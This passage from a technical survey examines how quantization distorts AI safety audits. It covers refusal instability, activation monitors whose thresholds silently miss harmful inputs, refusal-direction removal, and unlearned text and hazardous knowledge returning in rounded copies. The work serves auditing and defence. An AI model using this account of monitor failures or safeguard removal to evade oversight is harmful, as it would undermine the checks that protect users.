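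Higher temperatures make labels less stable. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four uncompressed models with 7 to 12 billion weights, five times at each temperature. The five labels were not all the same for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests at temperature 0, and for 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. These figures are not directly comparable with Kaya's, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. They also include changes between refusing and partly complying, and some errors by the AI judge. Larsen examined Llama-3.1-8B more closely and found that labels were least stable for requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether an answer does harm.

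Temperature can change the average too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising it from 0 to 0.7 made all the Llama-based models more harmful but had no visible effect on the Mistral-based ones. Prasad and Pal tested whether quantization and temperature worsen each other's effects, using six temperatures at each precision. The combined damage was mostly no greater than the sum of the two separate effects, so a high temperature alone is no reason to expect compression to do more damage.

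### Controls for a paired test

An auditor can remove most of these false effects by running both versions in the same way, and has to measure the rest.

1. **Software:** Run the reference model in the same program as the copy. If the copy is a GGUF file, make a 16-bit GGUF file of the reference model as well.
2. **Template:** Send both versions the same token numbers, so that neither program can format the prompt differently. Fix the date too. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date, and Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that when a test ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts got different answers for that reason alone.
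3. **Batch and hardware:** Use the same GPUs, batches and padding, or send one request at a time.
4. **Sampling:** Use the same temperature and length limit, and draw several answers per prompt if the temperature is above zero. For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.0, Larsen found that one answer matched the majority verdict 90.3% of the time and that three answers raised this to about 95%.
5. **Scoring:** Apply the same rule to both versions. Keep the full answers and the score of every option, so that others can try a different rule.
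6. **Repeat run:** Run the reference model at least twice.
7. **Human labels:** Have people label answers from both versions without knowing which is which.

The repeat run shows how many items flip without compression only if it varies something that also varies in practice, such as the batch order or the random seed. LLM.int8() gave identical results whenever the batches were identical, so a plain rerun would have suggested that its answers were perfectly stable. One repeat is not enough to judge the average score on a short test such as AIME, and Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs with error bars. For a single run at temperature zero, they recommend calculating in 32 bits. Storing the weights in 32 bits as well doubles the memory, so they also offer a version that stores them in 16 bits. An auditor who uses this version gets more repeatable answers, but the public service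 probably uses slightly different arithmetic.

Human labels are expensive, and an auditor would need roughly 1,500 of them to narrow the range of −23 to +31 points that Abbas and colleagues got from 51 labels to about 5 points either way. Concentrating on answers whose label changed, as Kaya did, is more efficient. For each model, Kaya labelled every pair of answers that the AI judge had scored differently, plus 25 pairs that it had called harmful in both versions and 25 that it had called harmless in both. The last group was too small. For Qwen2.5-3B, those 25 pairs stood for 393, so one harmful answer that the judge had missed counted almost sixteen times, which helps explain why the human estimate was so uncertain. With a hundred pairs from that group, each would have counted about four times.

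If the reference model is available only through a hosted interface, the auditor can't control its software or how requests are batched. Repeating the same prompts at different times of day at least shows how much the service varies, but it won't reveal constant differences between the provider's software and the auditor's. The comparison will still count those differences as effects of compression.

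## Interpretability findings across precisions

An auditor who has a model's weights can read its activations as well as its answers. Reading activations avoids the problems of scoring written text, but the findings depend directly on numbers that quantization changes.

### Probes, steering directions and features

A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from activations. To build one for harmful requests, the auditor runs several hundred harmful and harmless requests through the model and records the hidden state at one layer. The auditor fits a coefficient for each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. An activation monitor is a probe that runs alongside a deployed model and raises an alarm when this sum passes a threshold.

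A steering direction is a vector added to or removed from a model's hidden state to change its behaviour. The simplest kind is the average hidden state on one set of texts minus the average on another. If the first set is harmful requests and the second is harmless ones, the result is often called the refusal direction. Adding it makes many chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes them comply with harmful ones.

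A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to split the hidden state into many features that are easier to interpret. It has two steps:

$$h = \sigma(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The first step turns the hidden state *x* into a longer list of features *h*, and the function *σ* sets most of them to zero for any given token. The second step rebuilds the hidden state from the few that remain. For example, one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B turns 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features. People then read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "legal language" or "flattery".

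All three tools are lists of numbers that make sense only in the coordinates of one model's hidden state. Training determines what each coordinate means, so two separately trained models could behave alike but use their coordinates quite differently. A compressed copy begins with the same weights as the reference model and keeps nearly the same coordinates, so a tool built for one may work on the other. But rounding moves the hidden state, by about 12.5 degrees in the 4-bit Qwen3-32B that Chen, Beyer and colleagues tested, and a tool that relies on small differences may then stop working.

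*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes interpretability research on quantized models as preliminary and fragmented. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no drastic change in the neurons of 4-bit and 8-bit copies. The number of "dead" neurons, which are almost never active, stayed about the same. This is mildly reassuring, but an auditor can't infer from it whether a particular feature or direction still means the same thing.

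### How many features survive rounding

Duan tested individual features by changing only the model's weights. Duan ran the same 500,000 tokens of text through the 16-bit Gemma-2-2B and a rounded copy, then applied a frozen public SAE, trained on the 16-bit model, to both models' hidden states at layer 12. This gave each feature one value per token from each model.

Duan then calculated the correlation between the two lists. Duan classified a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. The results cover the 7,144 features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the 16-bit model.

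| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features fell below the cutoff, so an auditor relying on perplexity would have missed the change.

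However, the 16-bit model's perplexity was 459 on short blocks of text and 46 with longer contexts. Both are very high for a working model of this size on Wikipedia text, so something in the set-up may have degraded every version. The improvement at 7 bits appeared with both context lengths and in five separate samples, but it might not occur in a model running normally. The feature measurements came from the same pipeline as the 459 figure, so the problem could affect them too.

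Duan's other model, the tiny Pythia-70M, had a similar survival curve, with 98.3% of features surviving at 8 bits, 62.4% at 6 bits and 14.5% at 4 bits. Its perplexity rose with each reduction in precision. Features therefore declined gradually in both models, but perplexity improved during that decline in only one.

The percentages also depend on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, survival would be 80.1% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44.4% with 0.95. A feature with a correlation of 0.85 still has some use, but the auditor can no longer assume it is active on the same tokens to the same degree.

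The 4-bit row probably overstates the loss of features in the copies most auditors use. Many 4-bit formats give each small group of weights its own scale, which Duan's simple rounding did not. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, rounded a different model's weights in groups and reports a relative weight error of 0.107 at 4 bits, which is about half of Duan's 4-bit error (0.214) and close to Duan's 5-bit error (0.100). If the two papers' measures are comparable, a grouped 4-bit copy may be more like Duan's 5-bit copy, in which 28% of the features survived, still a poor result for anyone who needs a particular feature.

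Quantization damages some features much more than others. In Gemma at 6 bits, only 5% of features survived in the quarter with the lowest peak activations, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Duan attributes this to noise from rounding errors, which overwhelms weak features first. Pruning Gemma to a similar perplexity damaged mostly the same features. Of the features that failed to survive under at least one of the two methods, 79% failed under both.

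Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about pruning. They removed half the targeted weights from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, then compared the original SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model. At layer 12 of Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variation in the pruned model's hidden states, almost as much as the new one (88.3%). They also tested whether changing an SAE's features could alter one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate without disturbing others. The original SAE did better for laureates and the new one for cities.

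These results are compatible with Duan's because the two studies measured different things. Good reconstruction shows that the set of features as a whole can still describe the pruned model's hidden states. It doesn't show that each feature responds to the same words as before, which an auditor relies on when reporting that "the deception feature was active." Gupte and colleagues left quantized models to future work.

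### What a cosine of 0.996 means

A steering direction averages over many prompts, so it should be sturdier than a single feature. Researchers usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated refusal directions for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and several compressed copies. The directions in the LLM.int8() and AWQ copies had cosine similarities of 0.990 to 0.996 with those in the original models. They concluded that quantization preserves the refusal mechanism. However, they list a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would make even the AWQ copies 8-bit, so their result may be weak evidence about 4-bit quantization.

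In the pruned copies, the most effective direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.34 to 0.90 with the original model's. In all but one of these copies, the direction was at a different layer or token position than in the original, so the low values partly come from comparing different places in the model. The exception had a similarity of 0.90.

Varshney objects that a cosine between two estimates is hard to interpret without knowing how much they would differ by chance. Even in one unchanged model, two samples of prompts give slightly different directions. A short calculation gives the expected agreement.

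Suppose the hidden state has *d* numbers, and within each class of request (harmful or harmless), each number varies around its class average with standard deviation *σ*. Let *δ* be the true distance between the two class averages, and *ρ* = *δ*/*σ*. The auditor has *n* prompts per class, splits them into halves *a* and *b*, and calculates a direction *r* from each half.

An average over *n*/2 prompts has an error variance of 2*σ*²/*n* in each coordinate. Subtracting one class average from the other adds their variances, which makes 4*σ*²/*n*. The halves contain different prompts, so their errors are independent and cancel on average when one multiplies the two directions. They don't cancel when one multiplies a direction by itself to get its squared length:

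$$\mathbb{E}[r_a \cdot r_b] = \delta^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert r_a \rVert^2\right] = \delta^2 + \frac{4d\sigma^2}{n}$$

The cosine is the product of the two directions divided by the product of their lengths, so it is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(r_a, r_b)] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

More prompts or better separated classes increase *κ* and bring the expected cosine closer to 1. Varshney measured a *ρ* of 61.3 at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose hidden state has 1,536 numbers. With 89 prompts per class, *κ* is about 218 and the expected cosine is 1 / (1 + 4/218), or 0.982. In a check with 256 prompts per class at six layers, the formula was within 0.0008 of the measured agreement.

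Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers in its hidden state. Its *ρ* is unknown, so Varshney calculated the expected cosine twice, once assuming *ρ* is the same as in Qwen and once assuming it grows with the square root of *d*.

| Prompts per class | Expected cosine, same *ρ* | Expected cosine, larger *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

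The interpretation of a published cosine of 0.996 between the two versions depends on the sample size. With 100 prompts per class, the versions agree better than two halves of one sample would, but with 1,024, the same cosine is no better than chance agreement within a single model, and possibly worse.

Varshney says that Chhabra and Khalili don't report this number, but they describe using 128 training prompts per class. If the published cosines come from those prompts, the expected values are 0.967 and 0.987, both below 0.996.

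That still doesn't establish that the direction was unchanged. The formula assumes different prompts in the two halves, but Chhabra and Khalili appear to have used the same prompts for the original and the copy. Both directions therefore share most of the sampling error, which cancels, so the cosine would be almost exactly 1 if rounding had no effect.

### Rotation at 4 bits

Varshney ran a better-controlled test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with simulated 8-bit and 4-bit copies, using the same 89 prompts per class for every version. Rounding adds errors that vary from prompt to prompt, so a direction calculated from a copy may be noisier than one from the original. To allow for this, Varshney split the prompts in half 200 times within each copy and measured how well the halves agreed.

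| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the copy's direction and the original's | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Average cosine between two halves within the copy | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Result | No movement detected | Rotation |

Varshney counts a direction as rotated if its cosine is more than two standard deviations below the average for the copy's own halves. At 4 bits the standard deviation was 0.0052, so the limit was 0.9699, and the measured cosine was below it. The shared prompts should have raised the cosine, making the limit harder to fall below.

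The rule can miss small rotations for the same reason, so Varshney doesn't claim that the 8-bit direction is equivalent to the original. But a cosine of 0.9999 is an angle of less than one degree, which hardly matters in practice. At 4 bits the angle is about 15 degrees. If an auditor applied the 4-bit copy's direction to the original model, about 96% of its length would lie along the original model's direction.

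In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) recalculated steering directions at each precision for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions controlled how positive an answer was or how long the model reasoned. Their cosine similarities with the 16-bit directions were 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in 4-bit NF4. Steering the tone of answers still worked in the quantized models, which suggests that a change of this size is tolerable. However, the experiment always steered each version with a direction calculated in that same version, so it didn't test whether directions transfer between precisions.

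*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tests whether a steering method fitted on a full-precision model still works on a quantized copy. The method reduces toxic text from Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B by grouping hidden states into clusters and pushing each token in a direction that depends on the nearest clusters. Makarov applied the full-precision fit to each model's NF4 copy and compared it with a version refitted on that copy. The transferred version never left significantly more toxicity than the refitted one, but the 95% intervals allow for an increase of up to 14% of the toxicity that remains after steering with a single direction.

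An auditor usually wants the opposite transfer, from the copy to the reference model. The directions are so similar that this will probably work too, but none of these studies tried it. The right steering strength may also differ between versions. Varshney generated 45,000 steered answers at three precisions, which could have helped settle this, but withheld the refusal rates because no one had checked the keyword detector that counted refusals.

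### Rankings and thresholds in monitors

A monitor has to score harmful requests higher than harmless ones, and its threshold has to lie between the two groups. Most studies report only the AUC, which measures the first requirement. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

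Quantization does very little harm to the performance of probes trained on the original model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, including detecting harmful requests and personal data, then applied the unchanged probes to modified versions of the models.

| Type of change | Combinations tested | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 |
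|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on an NF4 copy | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Each combination is one version of a model with one task, layer and sample of training data. The 840 quantization results come from only seven compressed copies, five of them made from the same Qwen model, so they are much weaker evidence than 840 independent tests. Still, the contrast with fine-tuning is clear in both models. Earlier probes may not keep working after an auditor fine-tunes a compressed copy to draw out a hidden ability.

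The probes were stable, whereas Duan found that most SAE features fail at 4 bits. Part of the difference is that NF4, GPTQ and AWQ round more carefully than the simple scheme in the SAE study. The tasks also differ. A probe combines evidence from the whole hidden state to separate two broad groups of requests, and many small errors cancel in the sum. Small errors can noticeably change a weak feature's activations, which must match token by token across precisions to produce a high correlation.

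A threshold set on one version of a model can miss inputs in another version, even when the scores still rank the inputs well. Suppose an auditor sets the threshold at 1.7 on one version, and every score in the other version is lower by 1.5. The ranking is the same, but inputs that scored between 1.7 and 3.2 on the first version now fall below the threshold and are no longer flagged.

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | AUC | Harmful requests above 1.7 |
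|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.3, 0.9, 1.4 | 2.0, 2.4, 3.1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Second version | −1.2, −0.6, −0.1 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.6 | 1 | 0 of 3 |

The scores are lower in the second version, but their order hasn't changed. The AUC is therefore perfect in both versions, even though the monitor misses every harmful request in the second. If the scores had risen instead, the monitor would have raised false alarms.

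Varshney produced the same failure with artificial data. A uniform shift left the AUC at 0.804, while accuracy at the original threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney weakened the signal instead of shifting it, the AUC fell too, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy.

An auditor can tell a shift in scores from a weaker signal by plotting the quantized model's scores against the original's for the same prompts. A pure shift moves the line without changing its slope, while a weaker signal flattens it. Shifts are plausible because some rounding schemes add an offset to the weights, but Varshney's example doesn't show how often they happen in real copies. Duan measured the share of harmful requests caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, but the published figures combine quantization with fine-tuning,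 so they don't show how often shifts happen either.

### Stable internals and changed refusals

Kadadekar also tried to use only the models' internals to identify the dangerous copies, which kept their quality but lost refusals. The comparison covered 17 versions of six models, including 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, seven of which were dangerous. Kadadekar used four diagnostics, none of which was a trained monitor like Duan's.

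| Diagnostic | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's uncertainty about its first token | No difference between dangerous and other copies |
| Cosine between the refusal directions of the copy and the original | Above 0.97 in every copy |
| Change in how confident the model was | No difference |
| Rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful requests | 1.39 times that of other neurons, but no higher in dangerous copies |

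One reading is that a quantized model can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally but act on that distinction less often. The refusal direction shows where the distinction lies in the hidden state, but not how strongly the later layers respond to it. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors it compares. A high cosine similarity between the refusal directions of the original and the quantized copy is therefore poor evidence that the copy still refuses.

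The switch between Ollama and Transformers may be a simpler explanation for at least some of the mismatch, because it may account for part of the measured loss of refusals. The internal diagnostics seem to have used Transformers throughout, so if the switch caused the loss, they may have found nothing because compression had changed little. With only seven dangerous copies and four others, they could have missed a moderate difference anyway.

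### What to recompute on the reference model

Claims about individual SAE features need rechecking if the copy has fewer than 8 bits per weight. The auditor can run the same text through the reference model, apply the same SAE, and correlate the activations of the handful of features the audit relies on between the two models. At 8 bits, checking the most important features is probably enough. The most doubtful claims are those about weak features and those that a feature was never active, because rounding may have pushed the feature below the level at which the SAE registers it.

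A probe's ranking of prompts is the finding most likely to transfer unchanged. Its threshold is less likely to transfer, so the auditor should reset it using scores from the reference model. This takes many prompts. If 10 of 1,000 harmless requests score above the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Steering directions from an 8-bit copy should work in the reference model with little loss. If the copy is 4-bit, it is safer to recalculate them, which takes a few hundred prompts. In both cases, the auditor should test the steered behaviour in the reference model, since the best steering strength may have changed. Any conclusion about what the model will do, such as whether it refuses, requires testing its answers.

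Most of these checks take much less compute than repeating the audit, because they need only one forward pass per prompt and no generated text. If the GPU is too small for the whole model, software can load one layer at a time and stop at the layer of interest. If that is too slow, the National Deep Inference Fabric can supply activations for the open-weight models it hosts.

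## Cases in which removed behaviour returned after quantization

Testing a quantized copy's answers matters most when an audit is supposed to confirm that a developer has trained a behaviour out of a model. In the best-documented case, a company had removed a model's refusals on political topics, but they returned in the 8-bit version, the one the company's customers used.

### Perplexity's R1-1776

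DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model refuses to answer many questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned R1 to answer them and published the result as R1-1776. The company tested the new model on a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship.

Rager and colleagues searched for refused topics in a 70-billion-parameter version without using a fixed list. Their crawler, which works by writing the first words of the model's answer, started from the phrase "a sensitive topic" and took the first ten items the model listed. It then had the model write six requests about each new item and respond to them. If the model refused at least half of them, the crawler counted the item as refused and used it to start another list. A language model then grouped the refused items into topics.

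The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, none of which the 16-bit model refused. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy left its reasoning empty and replied that it could not answer. The 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described the protests.

Perplexity's public service behaved much like the 8-bit copy. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the unquantized model during development but deployed a quantized one, which censored far more. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

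The fine-tuning had removed the refusals from the 16-bit model, as the company claimed, but they returned in the 8-bit copy its customers used. An auditor who tested only one version would have either missed the customers' refusals or reported that the fine-tuning had failed, even though it had worked in the 16-bit model.

The count of ten doesn't measure the size of the difference, because the crawler turns each refusal rate into a yes or no. An item refused two times out of six by one version and three times by the other would count as a difference. Differences that small are unlikely to explain ten topics that all changed in the same direction, and the public service showed the same pattern.

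The R1-1776 case is unusual, since 8-bit copies generally refuse about as often as their originals. However, most of the comparisons showing this tested refusals that the developer wanted to keep, whereas R1-1776 went through a later round of training to suppress refusals that the model had already learned.

### Unlearned text that returned at 4 bits

Researchers have studied this kind of reversal more systematically in unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. Developers use it to remove private or copyrighted material without retraining the model from scratch.

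In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from one model and a set of BBC news articles from another. They used two basic methods. Gradient ascent makes the correct next word in the unwanted texts less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO) uses those texts as examples of answers the model should not give. Both methods can ruin a model, so the researchers also combined each with a safeguard, either ordinary training on related texts that the model should keep or a penalty for changing its predictions on them.

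One of their tests gives the model the opening of a passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the original wording, with 100 as a perfect match. These are the scores for the novels:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not listed | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
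| Gradient ascent with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with ordinary training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Successful unlearning would bring a model close to the second row. At full precision and 8 bits, all four methods appear to have done this or gone further. At 4 bits, three of the four models reproduced most of what the quantized original did. The fourth, which used gradient ascent with ordinary training, ended only about 4 points above a model that had never seen the novels.

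On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ brought back about as much removed material as simple rounding did. Gradient ascent without a safeguard broke the model, which scored zero even on material it was supposed to keep. That is the only reason the removal seemed to hold at 4 bits.

Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods with a safeguard, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Such percentages depend heavily on the denominator. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives 13% and 54% for the news articles. Dividing the wording scores by the unquantized original's score reproduces both figures, but dividing by the quantized original's score turns the 54% into 92%. Because news prose is partly predictable, a quantized model that had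 never seen the articles would also "retain" 54% by the second calculation, so the novels are better evidence of recovery.

Unlearning had also damaged, to different degrees, knowledge the models were supposed to keep. The four models scored between 33.7 and 58.6 on questions testing this knowledge, which was related to the novels. After 4-bit quantization, all four scored between 50.4 and 53.2, close to the quantized original's 50.5. Quantization seems to have undone much of the unlearning, including its side effects.

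### Tests on other models

Later studies found less recovery. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) analysed roughly 400 versions of a one-billion-weight Llama model, each trained to forget a tenth of TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers excluded versions that had lost more than a fifth of their general usefulness and scored the stability of each measure of forgetting, with 1 meaning that 4-bit rounding brought nothing back.

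Word overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones scored 0.93 and did not generally jump after quantization. The probability the model gave to the forgotten answers scored only 0.60. Membership inference tests, which use a model's probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data, scored between 0.48 and 0.61. The 4-bit copies' written answers therefore mostly stayed free of the forgotten material, while their probabilities moved back towards the original model's.

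Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, point out that quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers the overlap with the forgotten answers and looks like better forgetting. They tested 150 unlearned models with a score that penalises changes in either direction, and most output-based measures were still stable, including overlap (0.93) and probability (0.92).

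Even within one study, recovery can depend on how the researchers apply the rounding. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained LoRA matrices on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make it unlearn TOFU facts. When they simulated 4-bit rounding, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent and from 0.8% to 15.1% for a related method. They saw no such recovery when they merged the matrices into the model and rounded it with real NF4 software. Real 8-bit rounding of the merged models did bring back some of the knowledge, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found.

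Khan and Sohel call 8-bit rounding harmless because every method in their simulation scored zero on the forgotten questions after rounding. But even methods that had never removed the knowledge fell from around 60% to zero. Real 8-bit quantization doesn't erase all of a model's knowledge, so the simulation probably broke the models. It used a single global scale, which one large weight can make far too coarse.

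Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, used four-option questions to test the removal of hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. After 4-bit quantization, models that had really forgotten the material regained at most 5 percentage points of accuracy according to the paper's summary, or 6 to 7 according to its introduction. The removal methods whose effects survived quantization had mostly changed the model little before it, lowering accuracy on the hazardous questions by an average of 1.6 points.

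The risk that removed material returns after 4-bit quantization depends on the model, the material and the software. The near-complete return of the novels is the most extreme result.

### Whether small changes round away

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Developers keep the changes small by using a low learning rate, which protects the model's other abilities. The old and new weights then usually round to the same value, so the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original. A commenter on the forum post *The "uncensored" Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* suggested the same explanation for Perplexity's model.

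Sadhu and colleagues measured updates 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between NF4 levels and concluded that such changes "round to zero". According to *QUAIL* (2026), an update smaller than half a rounding step has no effect.

How quantization affects a fine-tuning change to a weight depends on the size of the change and on how close the weight was to a rounding boundary. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, so that a weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2 and the nearest boundary is at 0.25. If fine-tuning moves the weight to 0.24, it still rounds to 0.2 and the change is lost. If fine-tuning moves it to 0.26, it rounds to 0.3, and a change of 0.03 becomes a change of 0.1.

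A short calculation, which is not an experimental result, shows what this means for many weights. Let *s* be the step and *δ* a shift smaller than the step, and assume that the original weights lie anywhere between two boundaries with equal probability. A weight crosses a boundary only if it starts within *δ* of it, and its rounded value then changes by a whole step:

$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{\delta}{s}, \qquad \text{average change} = \frac{\delta}{s}\cdot s = \delta, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\delta(s-\delta)}$$

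If the quantization step is 0.1 and each weight shifts by 0.01, nine weights in ten round to the same value as before and the tenth moves by 0.1. The average shift is still 0.01, but rounding adds noise to each weight. When the shift is 100 times smaller than the step, that noise is about ten times the shift.

For updates of the size that Sadhu and colleagues measured, only about 0.1% to 2% of the rounded weights would differ between the original and the unlearned model, so Zhang and colleagues are right that the two quantized models have nearly identical weights. The fine-tuning may still have an effect, though, because the few weights that changed moved much further than they did in training.

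Whether the model's behaviour changes depends on how much the shifts add up or cancel out. An output might sum 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of the same size. If every shift pushes the output in the same direction, the combined shift is 9.4 times the noise for updates 47 times smaller than the step, and 2.2 times the noise for updates 828 times smaller. If most of the shifts cancel and only a tenth of the combined shift remains, these ratios fall to 0.94 and 0.22. The noise is then larger than the effect of the training, and the trained behaviour may well be lost.

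The calculation fails for weights that already equal an allowed value. A weight of 0.20 moved to 0.24 always rounds back to 0.20, so *QUAIL*'s half-step rule holds for them. If someone expands a 4-bit release to 16 bits, fine-tunes it gently and rounds it to the same levels again, most of the fine-tuning could therefore disappear.

### Why R1-1776 is harder to explain

An 8-bit step is about 18 times smaller than a 4-bit step for the same weights, which cuts the noise to about a quarter. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that the removed behaviour did not return in 8-bit copies, but it makes R1-1776 harder to explain. Perplexity's fine-tuning may have changed the weights unusually little, or the 8-bit software may also have rounded the activations, which the calculation ignores. Another commenter on the forum post wanted to see how much fine-tuning had changed the weights.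 Anyone could check this by subtracting one model's weights from the other's, since the weights of both 70-billion-parameter models are public.

The commenters also suggested that quantization restored the model's original behaviour because DeepSeek had trained R1 in an 8-bit format. This doesn't readily explain the behaviour of the audited model, whose weights derive from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. It could apply to the full-size R1-1776, whose starting weights came from DeepSeek's 8-bit training, particularly if someone rounded it back to the same 8-bit levels.

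Some evidence suggests that 8-bit rounding can damage other recently learned behaviour. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Tencent, describes a pilot in which a model lost a trained writing style under standard FP8 quantization. The engineers attribute the loss to noise that overwhelms small weight changes, and they recovered the style by choosing the rounding to preserve the direction of those changes.

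### Fragile forgetting

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need the weights to return to their old values. They write the effect of rounding on a training objective *L* as

$$L(W+\Delta) \approx L(W) + g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

where *W* stands for the weights, *Δ* for the rounding errors, *g* for the slope of the objective and *H* for its curvature. If the curvature is high, even a small error has a large effect. They moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions and found that forgetting broke down much faster than the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. By this account, unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region where it withholds the text, and almost any disturbance can push it out.

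The account fits the calculation, since rounding adds noise. It is less able to explain why the models' damaged knowledge improved to the level of the quantized original, because noise usually makes a model worse. A control like Kaya's, with random errors of the same size added to the unlearned model, would help separate the two explanations. If the novels came back just as strongly, fragility alone could explain the recovery.

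A model's score can move back towards an earlier value without the model itself reverting. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and tested models on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3% before safety and instruction training and 62.6% after it. With each of four advanced rounding methods, the trained model's score fell to between 51.6% and 57.5%, which looks like a partial reversal.

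Perplexity, however, rose from 6.14 before that training to 7.23 after it, and to between 8.29 and 9.22 in the four quantized copies. If rounding had simply undone the training, perplexity should have fallen towards 6.14. General damage to the model probably explains a good part of the lower safety scores.

### Repairs and their cost

Most repairs either make the unlearning changes larger or simulate rounding during training so that the model learns to keep them. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the model most closely tied to the unwanted text. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during training and updated only selected layers. The table compares 4-bit copies after gradient ascent with the penalty on the news articles.

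| 4-bit model | Matching wording | Questions on removed articles | Questions on material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, no repair | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| With SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| With the method of Wang and colleagues | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Never trained on the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

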